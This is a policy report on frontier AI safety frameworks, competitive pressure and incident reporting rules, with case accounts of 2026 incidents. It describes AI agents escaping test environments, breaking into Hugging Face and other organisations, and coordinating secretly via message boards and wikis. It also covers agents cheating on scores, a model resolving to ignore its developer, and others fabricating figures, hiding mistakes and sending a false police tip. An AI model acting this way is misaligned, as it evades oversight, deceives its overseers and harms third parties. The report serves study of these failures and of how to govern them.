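Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards they will apply when a model becomes dangerously capable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last updated on 15 April 2025, includes a section on what to do if another developer releases a dangerously capable model without comparable safeguards. In the post announcing the update, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI summarised its answer as "we may adjust our requirements".

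The reasoning is based on marginal risk, the risk that one more release adds to existing risk. If anybody can get dangerous help from a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's own model prevent less harm. OpenAI commits to confirming rigorously that this situation has arisen before it lowers its requirements. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. "To avoid a race to the bottom on safety", it must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

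The last condition limits how far OpenAI can lower its protection. Suppose protection were scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 9 and a rival at 5. OpenAI could go down to 6 but not to 4. If every developer had the same rule, none could go below the others, so they could not keep lowering protection in response to each other. But a single company without such a rule could lead the rest to drop almost to its own level. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether its change was safe. Critics objected to the clause within a day, and Fortune (2025) quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, in its account of the objections.

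A second, less conspicuous provision in the same document also concerns rivals. When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether a new model's safeguards are good enough, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", using public evidence about the safeguards on competitors' models. This provision does not require OpenAI to announce that a rival's behaviour affected the decision.

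Better information about rivals could therefore stop OpenAI from relaxing its rules because of a false rumour, or it could supply the confirmation that the clause requires before relaxing them. If OpenAI keeps its promise to acknowledge any use of the clause, outsiders should at least know when it has been used.

OpenAI had not replaced its Preparedness Framework by the end of summer 2026. In May, when it published a companion document on its legal obligations, OpenAI wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. In August it announced that it would revise the rules, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that it was still using the framework to classify its model Astra on 1 September.

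### Anthropic's change of policy

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to stop training more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place first. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that halting would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic promised to publish more about the risks of its models and to at least match its competitors' safety efforts. It would delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

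Kaplan's reason resembles Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' argument that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had raced. But their model also gives a reason to keep a unilateral commitment, because a firm that convincingly promises to be cautious can lead its competitors to slow down. Anthropic evidently did not expect this effect, or expected it to be too small.

Anthropic's view of its own position matters more under the new condition that it would pause only when it leads. The condition resembles the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader can take more safety precautions the further ahead it is. Anthropic would have a stronger case for a delay if capability assessments showed it was well ahead, and no case if they showed a close race.

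Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and cited the February decision among its reasons.

This is the clearest case of a developer giving competition as its reason for weakening a safety commitment. Competition may not have been the whole reason, though. A company that finds a promise too expensive, or no longer thinks it sensible, can cite competition instead, and outsiders can't observe what it would have done without rivals.

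### How long companies test

Most of the evidence on testing time comes from anonymous sources. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. People familiar with the process attributed the shorter testing to pressure to release models quickly and stay competitive. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's new framework appeared shortly after reports of the shorter testing.

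OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. In the framework, OpenAI similarly writes that it can now improve and release models more often, and so needs tests that keep up. Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests before release. Experts follow with slower work, such as laboratory studies, when the internal safety group asks for more evidence.

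This answer is reasonable, because a computer can run in an afternoon what once took a team weeks. But it doesn't address the GPT-4 tester's point. Automated tests check for dangers that somebody has already thought of, and people may need time with a new model to find the others.

Testing before release also covers only some of the risk, since companies use their models internally first. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters in September 2026 that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that safeguards were off when their models broke into other companies' systems during tests that summer.

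Haste is one possible explanation, and the needs of testing are another. Testing what a model can do at its most dangerous requires a version that rarely refuses, and OpenAI's framework calls for one. But a developer can turn off a model's refusals and still monitor it, so the missing monitoring is harder to justify as part of a test.

Changes in staffing are also hard to interpret. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Even an undisputed reorganisation would not show whether anyone had shortened a test.

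There is no public record of how long any frontier developer tested each of its models. To create one, a company would have to publish when each model was ready to test, which tests it ran, how long each test took and when the model launched. Researchers have only launch dates and a few leaks, so they can't tell whether testing became shorter after a rival's launch.

### When companies hurry and when they slow down

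Companies can move staff quickly when a rival catches up. In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and told staff to prioritize improving ChatGPT over other projects, mainly because of the threat from Google's Gemini (Futurism, *Sweating AI Bullets*). Fortune (2025) compared his response to the "lockdowns" that Mark Zuckerberg had ordered when Google started a social network to compete with Facebook. The projects Altman reportedly delayed included advertising and a personal assistant, so the episode is evidence that OpenAI reacts strongly to a competitor, but not that it cut back safety work to do so.

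Eight months later, OpenAI slowed down. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company said it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI said it slowed down because its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and because early evidence suggested that Astra might be able to carry out very serious cyberattacks.

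OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. The announcement did not make the pause conditional on what rivals did. Gioino reported that in late September, OpenAI disclosed another escape from a test environment and paused training again.

These pauses are evidence that competition doesn't always prevent a developer from slowing down. But a company may accept a two-week pause if it doesn't expect to fall behind its rivals, and OpenAI also had its reputation to protect after a public failure. Both times, it was responding to its own models' behavior. For incident sharing to have the same effect, a developer would have to slow down after reading about a failure at another company.

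## What developers must report, and why they hold back

A developer can respond to another company's failure only if it hears about it. In the summer of 2026, that depended mostly on whether someone chose to disclose the failure. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the companies that said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations or websites. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from that September, points out that the public learned of such incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies their agents had breached. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, but the public did not learn of the incidents through them.

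### From detection to a report

Before a developer can report an incident, someone has to notice it. According to CyberScoop, many of the companies' own researchers think that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. Chris Painter of METR told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch models under test, because there is too much data for people to read. The voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published that month recommend that companies prepare for this stage, for example by deciding how they will score an incident's severity and opening a channel for outsiders to report what an agent has done to them.

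Legal reporting deadlines start only once the developer learns of an incident. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours after it determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Even if the false tip to the Philadelphia police had been serious enough to fall under such a law, the 72 hours would have begun only when Anthropic noticed it, about two months later. Such a deadline speeds up reporting once a company knows about an incident, but gives it no reason to look harder for incidents it hasn't noticed.

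The event must also be serious enough. Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds of "critical safety incident" that California's SB 53 covers. Three require actual harm: a catastrophe, death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

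New York's law counts an incident as a catastrophe only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). OpenAI's agents did not cause harm on that scale when they broke into Hugging Face, and California officials said the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold. New York has adopted California's definition, so a similar breach would probably fall below New York's threshold too.

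OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. But GovAI notes that EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers, so even a report that reaches a government may lead to neither.

### The rules in December 2026

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The other arrangements in the table already apply.

| Arrangement | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Near misses | Internal testing | Do other developers see the lesson? |
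|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Only dangerous deception | Yes, if the event meets the definition | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Only dangerous deception | Yes, if the event meets the definition | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |
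| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | 2 to 15 days | No | Disputed | No routine sharing |
| White House task force | AI developers | Incidents involving their models | Immediately | Not specified | Not specified, but the demand followed test incidents | Not specified |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Organisations training or testing highly capable agents | Control incidents | None in law | Yes | Yes | If the developer publishes it |

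The EU's AI Act has two sets of reporting rules. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Sidhu and colleagues give its deadlines as 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise. Frontier models fall under Article 55, which requires their makers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, uses the same three deadlines as Article 73 and adds a 5-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers say the Act's research exemption covers the summer's tests.

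In New York, developers send the report to a new state office, which may pass it to other government bodies and must consider sending it to the attorney general. The public can't obtain it under the state's freedom of information law. From 2028, the office will send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information", leaving out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. If an agent defeats a safeguard in January 2027, other developers may not officially learn of it until a year later, and the office may have removed the details they would need to check their own safeguards.

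The office will also receive information that looks more like a capability assessment. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must send it summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The office must limit access to these summaries to authorised staff, so the law keeps rivals from seeing the information most likely to provoke them.

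Federal arrangements are newer and looser. In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. According to Hoefer, it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the process. The practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are more detailed. Hoefer mentions tamper-resistant logs, root-cause analysis and stronger controls before the agent resumes work. These practices are voluntary, but New York could give federal guidance some legal force. The state's office may designate a federal document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer could then choose to follow that document instead of the state's rule, but would break New York law if it failed to meet the document's standards.

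Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. In the United States, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists sharing incident information as an area for future work.

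All of these rules rely heavily on developers to observe their own models. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that this fails for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't see what happens on other people's computers. They also object to deciding which models the law covers by the computing power used in training, which is a poor guide to how much freedom an agent has or which tools it can use. New York will also let the public report incidents, which partly answers the first objection if the people affected realise that an AI system was responsible.

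### Why a developer stays silent

A candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer points out that such a report could be as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. New York's exemption from freedom of information requests doesn't by itself stop a court from ordering a company to produce the same facts in a lawsuit.

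Customers may leave for a competitor whose agents have no known record of breaking into other companies. Investors may pay less for the shares, which mattered to Anthropic in October 2026, when it disclosed several incidents and filed for a stock market listing in the same month. (A company that sells shares also runs a legal risk if it hides something investors needed to know, so investors are not simply a reason for silence.)

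*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, reviews reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, medicine and rail. Legal uncertainty and fear of liability are among the most common reasons people and companies give for not reporting. In one survey the review cites, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected their reports from use in court. Physicians might not act as they said they would, but their answers are consistent with their incentives.

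A company can expect to save money by hiding an incident if the incident is unlikely enough to come out. Suppose that disclosing it costs the company 15 and being caught hiding it costs 50, counting legal bills, lost sales and damage to its reputation. If there is a 20% chance that the incident will come out anyway, hiding it costs 0.2 × 50 = 10 on average, which is less than the cost of disclosure. At a 40% chance, hiding it costs 20 on average, so the company should disclose. The two options cost the same at 15/50, or 30%.

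Some incidents are much more likely than others to become public. If an agent breaks into another company's systems, the victim may notice and disclose it, but if an agent switches off a monitor inside its developer's own network, perhaps only a few employees will ever know. A company that follows its financial interest will therefore report break-ins at other companies more readily than internal incidents, and near misses least of all.

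The fines in New York's law, at most $1 million for a large developer's first violation, hardly change this calculation. If the numbers above are in millions of dollars, the maximum fine raises the cost of being caught from 50 to 51, and the chance of discovery at which disclosure becomes worthwhile falls from 30% to 29.4%. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million, and if the numbers are in millions of euros, disclosure would become worthwhile at about a 4% chance of discovery. But the fine would have this much effect only if the company expected to be fined close to the maximum, and the Commission has had the power to impose these fines only since August 2026.

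### Rivals who benefit without paying

Suppose the same report would save each of four rivals 6 by letting them repair a weakness before it hurt them. The report would save the industry 24 at a cost of 15, but the company that wrote it would bear the whole cost and get none of the savings. In a race, that company would be even worse off, because its rivals could spend their savings on catching up.

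Economists studied this problem when the US government began encouraging companies to share information about computer security. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled firms deciding how much to spend on security. When the firms share what they know, each can reach a given level of security more cheaply, and each spends less. Security can rise or fall, depending on whether the shared information makes up for the cut in spending. But unless firms are rewarded for sharing or penalized for not sharing, each tries to take information without giving any, and the benefits disappear.

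Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) are more hopeful in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. In their model, sharing information and spending on security reinforce each other, and when one firm does more, its competitor does too. Sharing is also worth more when the firms' products are close substitutes, so close competitors have more to gain from it. That is encouraging for AI, where customers switch easily between models.

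Both models fit AI developers imperfectly. They deal with attacks by outsiders, in which a firm that reports a breach can present itself as a victim. In a control incident, the company's own product caused the harm, so admitting it probably hurts the company more. The firms in Gal-Or and Ghose's model also compete on price, with no large prize for being first. Wei and Heim suspect that competition in AI may discourage voluntary reporting, and note that developers have been reluctant to share information about their models and training data. The mandatory rules in the table reduce free-riding only a little, because they require developers to inform governments, which largely decide whether anyone else benefits.

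### How penalties reward both safety and concealment

Incident reports could weaken a race through the same penalties that make companies reluctant to disclose, because those penalties also make accidents expensive. Suppose skipping a test lets a company release a model earlier, which is worth 4, but adds 10 percentage points to the chance of an accident that would cost it 50 in lawsuits and lost customers. Skipping the test then has an expected cost of 5 and a gain of 4, so the company runs the test, whatever its rivals do. If only half of accidents come to light, the expected cost falls to 2.5 and the company skips the test. Reporting can make the test worthwhile again by making accidents visible to people who can penalise the company.

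The best figures on this come from data breaches. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari (2023), which found that complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average when firms had to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general, possibly because the duty deterred unsafe practices. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. People who know about a breach can protect themselves, which could explain part of these falls, but the falls are also consistent with companies taking more care when failures become visible.

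Penalties can also make concealment more attractive, depending on what they punish. The company in the earlier example pays 15 if it discloses an incident and 50 if it is caught hiding one, so hiding is cheaper on average when the chance of discovery is below 30%. A fine of 20 for the accident itself, however it comes to light, raises those costs to 35 and 70 and the threshold to 50%. If the fine applies only to concealment, disclosure still costs 15 and the threshold falls to about 21%. Lawmakers who want candid reports therefore have to penalize concealment more heavily than the accident itself.

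New York's law partly does this, since it penalizes failing to report and making certain false statements. But it also penalizes a large developer that fails to follow its own safety framework, and an honest incident report could be evidence of that failure. Matias and Zhang warn that the law gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting.

Companies can also avoid reporting without lying outright. Wei and Heim describe car manufacturers that exploited unclear rules by insisting that faults were not related to safety. One later recalled vehicles for those same faults. Firms that expect lawsuits may also write less down. An AI developer might keep fewer logs of what its agents did, which would leave its own engineers with less to learn from.

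### What candour cost in 2026

Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission would presumably be investigating the hacks and the companies' precautions, not their decision to disclose them, and if a regulator ignored such admissions, there would be no penalty for carelessness. But a developer whose agents did the same thing without anyone noticing faces no investigation, and other developers will notice this when they decide whether to disclose.

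Anthropic had a milder experience with the Philadelphia police. It told them about the false tip in early October, and they criticised the delay. The criticism was fair, but Anthropic would have avoided it, at least for a while, by saying nothing.

Reporting also depends on employees being willing to raise problems. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that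 talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how the company had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements which account is right. A company needs rules on confidential information, and an employee can break them while working on safety. But the effect on other staff depends on what they believe, and some will avoid all contact with evaluators if they can't tell what is allowed. Labour unions help run some of aviation's voluntary reporting programmes, but Wei and Heim note that AI companies have virtually no unions that could do the same.

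### Proposed repairs and their critics

GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations. Two would extend what developers must report to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Three would make incidents harder to hide or misdescribe: independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, more reliable ways to trace an action to the agent that took it, and rules on which data developers must preserve. The brief also recommends trying out safe harbours, which protect a company from some penalties for what it reports. Finally, it recommends requiring developers to plan how they will fix a failure, having someone check that they do, and sharing the lessons with the whole industry.

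In the earlier calculation, preserving data and tracing agents raise the chance of discovery, while a safe harbour lowers the cost of disclosure. If that cost falls from 15 to 8, the break-even point drops to 16%, so disclosure becomes the better choice at a 20% chance of discovery. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also proposes protection from liability, along with a deposit that developers would pay before joining a reporting scheme. They would get it back gradually as long as they took part in good faith, though someone would have to judge what that means. Losing a deposit of 20 would raise the cost of being caught from 50 to 70, which has the same effect as a fine that applies only to concealment.

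Safe harbours can weaken a company's incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose the company deciding whether to skip a test could halve the cost of an accident, from 50 to 25, by reporting it promptly. The extra 10 percentage points of risk from skipping the test would then have an expected cost of 2.5 instead of 5. That is less than the 4 the company gains by releasing early, so it would skip the test and report any accident that followed. A narrower safe harbour could stop regulators and plaintiffs from using the report itself but let them prove their case with other evidence. Victims would keep more of their rights, but the company would have less reason to trust the protection.

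Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two usually call for opposite designs. They suggest that a government wanting both may need separate systems. In aviation, for example, NASA receives confidential reports, and the regulator generally can't use them for enforcement. New York is building a single system, where the office that receives the reports must consider passing them to the attorney general, who can seek penalties.

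The case for protection is stronger for near misses, since nobody has suffered harm that needs compensating. Wei and Heim describe a consensus among researchers that companies and staff should be able to report their own near misses without punishment. But one estimate they cite puts near misses at up to 300 times as frequent as harmful events, so a regulator that required reports of all of them could overlook the few that matter.

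Independent investigation requires investigators whom both sides accept. CyberScoop reports that critics think OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the two companies don't use established cybersecurity firms. Investigators also can't rely on a model's own explanation of an incident. Matias and Zhang say that training by reinforcement learning can give a model an incentive to mislead investigators, and researchers have no reliable way to minimise this.

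Companies may also decline to join a scheme that protects them. NASA runs a confidential system for reporting close calls on American railways, based on its aviation system. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some left because they thought it ineffective. There are far fewer frontier AI developers to persuade, but if one stayed out, the others would miss a much larger share of the reports.

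## How one developer's incident can make the others safer

Even if every developer joined a reporting scheme, a report would prevent further failures only if somebody acted on it. Someone has to notice a failure and work out why it happened. Other developers then have to learn the explanation, look for the same fault in their own systems, and fix it. In the summer of 2026, several of the largest American developers went through these steps and published enough dates to show which ones took the most time.

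### From a failure to a repair

Finding out why an agent failed takes more information than finding out what it did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, such as its training data or standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as a vague task or a tool with more access than the job requires. Cognitive errors are the agent's own mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. One incident can have causes of all three kinds. If hidden text on a web page tricks an agent into sending out private data, the page is a contextual cause, and the developer's failure to filter what the agent reads is a system cause. Blocking the page would stop this attack, while better filtering might stop others too.

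To tell these causes apart, an investigator needs logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system and details of its tools. The agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, can also help because it may show whether the agent misunderstood its task or knowingly cheated. But Ezell and colleagues note that public incident databases usually lack this material, because reporting is voluntary and the material can be sensitive.

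Public records are more useful for deciding what to look for. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records of events disclosed since 2022. In 92 of them, the agent failed without an attacker provoking it. The paper compares the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, and finds that every case involves an attacker. A developer that relied on those cases alone would never test for unprovoked failures, the kind that caused most trouble in 2026.

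The registry can't show how often agents fail, since nobody knows how many runs went well. It also can't show which safeguards work, because the public sources contain too little information about them. To learn what to repair and how, a developer needs a detailed account from the company where the failure happened.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In May 2026, agents in OpenAI's training runs began using an internal software service as a message board to communicate with each other, although OpenAI meant most of them to work separately. Some also reached the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a team at the company noticed the messages and the internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the security response in July did not know about the message board or see why it mattered.

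On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test. OpenAI later acknowledged in its technical report that the staff on call had advised that the test did not have to stop. A week later the agents' activity brought down the internal service. OpenAI rebuilt it, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The next day agents reached the internet again by a different route, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

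OpenAI's repair in early July failed because the company didn't fully understand the cause of the fault. The responders treated it as a security breach and closed the hole. But training may have reinforced the agents' habit of looking for ways around obstacles, and the agents soon found another hole.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system, but the company did not yet know whose it was. OpenAI's own monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July. OpenAI connected it to Hugging Face the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July. The team had first seen the messages about eight weeks earlier, and recognising the problem took almost all of that time. Once OpenAI understood that its agents were responsible, it told the public within about a day, although Hugging Face's disclosure had already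 made the breach hard to hide.

OpenAI took another five weeks to publish an explanation. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), three researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their own analysis alongside OpenAI's in late August. OpenAI identified four patterns of behaviour behind the breach: agents cheated to raise their scores, kept going on tasks that looked impossible, communicated without permission and adopted each other's goals.

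Other developers could apply some of these findings directly. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board during the breach. Other developers can check their own tests for tasks that may have no solution, and give agents an acceptable way to stop. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

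The flaws in the internal service were the easiest findings to share. OpenAI reported them to JFrog, which makes the software. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a record of these incidents, found that JFrog credited OpenAI staff with eight discoveries in the notes for one new version. Every company that installs the update gets those fixes without having to read an incident report, but an update like this can't fix an agent's tendency to cheat.

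### What other developers found when they looked

Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which a model could have reached the internet. Within a day it had found that its models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest incident to April. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

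It is quite likely that nobody would have found these incidents without OpenAI's disclosure. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. Anthropic says it began the review in response to OpenAI.

Anthropic's fault was different from OpenAI's. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the tests. So Anthropic learned from OpenAI to search its own logs, which it could do a month before OpenAI published its explanation. A report can help other developers even when it contains very little technical detail.

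Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection before the review. Anthropic told Irregular about it on 27 July. Irregular says it notified the affected developers in late July and had fixed all known faults on its side weeks before *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported its statement. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed the same issue was behind breaches at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Within about ten days, OpenAI's disclosure had led to the discovery of a fault that affected four developers, apparently including OpenAI itself. This is the best evidence from 2026 that developers can learn from each other's incidents.

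Most of this learning happened in private. Meta confirmed its incident in early August, after a news report. Google confirmed its own on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal approached it. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google had known since late July but felt that the hacks did not require public disclosure. Google's reasons, which Willison quotes, were that the model had not harmed the companies and had stopped as soon as it identified them as real.

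Google's silence probably made little difference to Irregular's other customers, because Irregular had already told them and repaired the fault. But developers who used other testing companies missed a comparison between two models. Google's model stopped when it identified its targets as real, while Anthropic's Opus 4.7 carried on. Anyone trying to train models to stop would want to know why the two behaved differently.

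An organisation that hears about an incident may still not recognise the same danger in its own work. From 25 to 28 July, days after OpenAI's announcement, the UK government's AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity tests in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to trick the maintainers of a piece of public software into accepting malicious code. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no harm. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access, so staff who thought of the Hugging Face incident as agents breaking out of a closed environment might not have seen its relevance to their own tests.

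Potential victims can learn from incidents too. In September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had been using public wikis to exchange messages. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites and found edits by such agents, starting in May, as well as hundreds of thousands of data queries. Some of the same researchers also reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public software library. OpenAI had not disclosed the attack, which Willison dates to May.

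### The disclosures of September and October

OpenAI disclosed six more incidents on 16 September, the earliest from October 2025. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that an unreleased model had written in its own working summaries that it should ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. Another model made up earnings figures when it could not find the real ones. Others tried to hide mistakes or uploaded files to public websites without asking.

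These cases are useful to other developers because most of them did little visible harm and would never have reached the news. OpenAI also set targets for publishing future cases, which any employee can flag. It aims to publish a case within six business days if it needs no further investigation, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, especially those involving other organisations, will take longer. An event like the Hugging Face breach would therefore probably fall outside both targets, although OpenAI says it may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends.

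Anthropic's July search covered only cybersecurity tests, but the real visa applications Anthropic disclosed in October came from a model doing an ordinary form-filling task. The model filed some of them in August, after Anthropic had announced closer monitoring of its tests. Anthropic had learned to look for test agents on the live internet, but it evidently had not yet applied the lesson to every kind of test.

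The model submitted the false tip about an unsolved murder through the Philadelphia police website, writing "I may have information regarding this case," according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). This happened in the month when Anthropic was searching its cybersecurity runs, but the company didn't notice the tip until about two months later. Anthropic told the police on 7 October and planned to publish a report, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, whereas Google knew about its incidents for about seven weeks before confirming them publicly.

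| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | When the public found out | Reported delay to a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 21 July | Some work on Astra, length unknown |
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems | From April | 24 July | 30 July | None |
| Google's model enters three companies' systems | May | Late July | 18 September | None |
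| OpenAI's six further incidents | From October 2025 | Not published | 16 September | None |
| Anthropic's model sends a false tip to the police | July | Late September | 9 October | None |

### Whether anyone slowed down

OpenAI is the only developer in the table that reported slowing its work on new models, and it was responding to its own incident. Its two-week pause covered only part of its training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. When some of the work on Astra resumed, OpenAI gave safety and alignment research first access to its new, more secure computing environments, so for a while the pause shifted its research towards safety.

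OpenAI said in August that it would still release Astra eventually. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the delay may have been the first time a frontier developer publicly slowed a model because of its cyber abilities. But OpenAI had not published a release date for Astra, so outsiders can't tell how far the launch slipped. OpenAI gave both the breach and Astra's own abilities as reasons for the delay, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

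Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble, but its report mentions no delay to a release. In September, Casar asked whether Anthropic would hold back training runs or launches until METR had finished reviewing the incidents. Anthropic had said in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It had also described its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (making a model behave as its developer intends).

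This distinction has some merit, since Anthropic's models had not broken through any barrier and had been told that nothing they encountered was real. But a company can always find differences between its rival's failure and its own situation, and use each one as a reason not to slow down. The distinction was also incomplete. Anthropic later tested two newer models in a simulation of one of the incidents, and they still took harmful actions at what it called "concerning rates", though far less often than the original model. They did so only after stating that their environment was simulated, so they might behave better in a real one.

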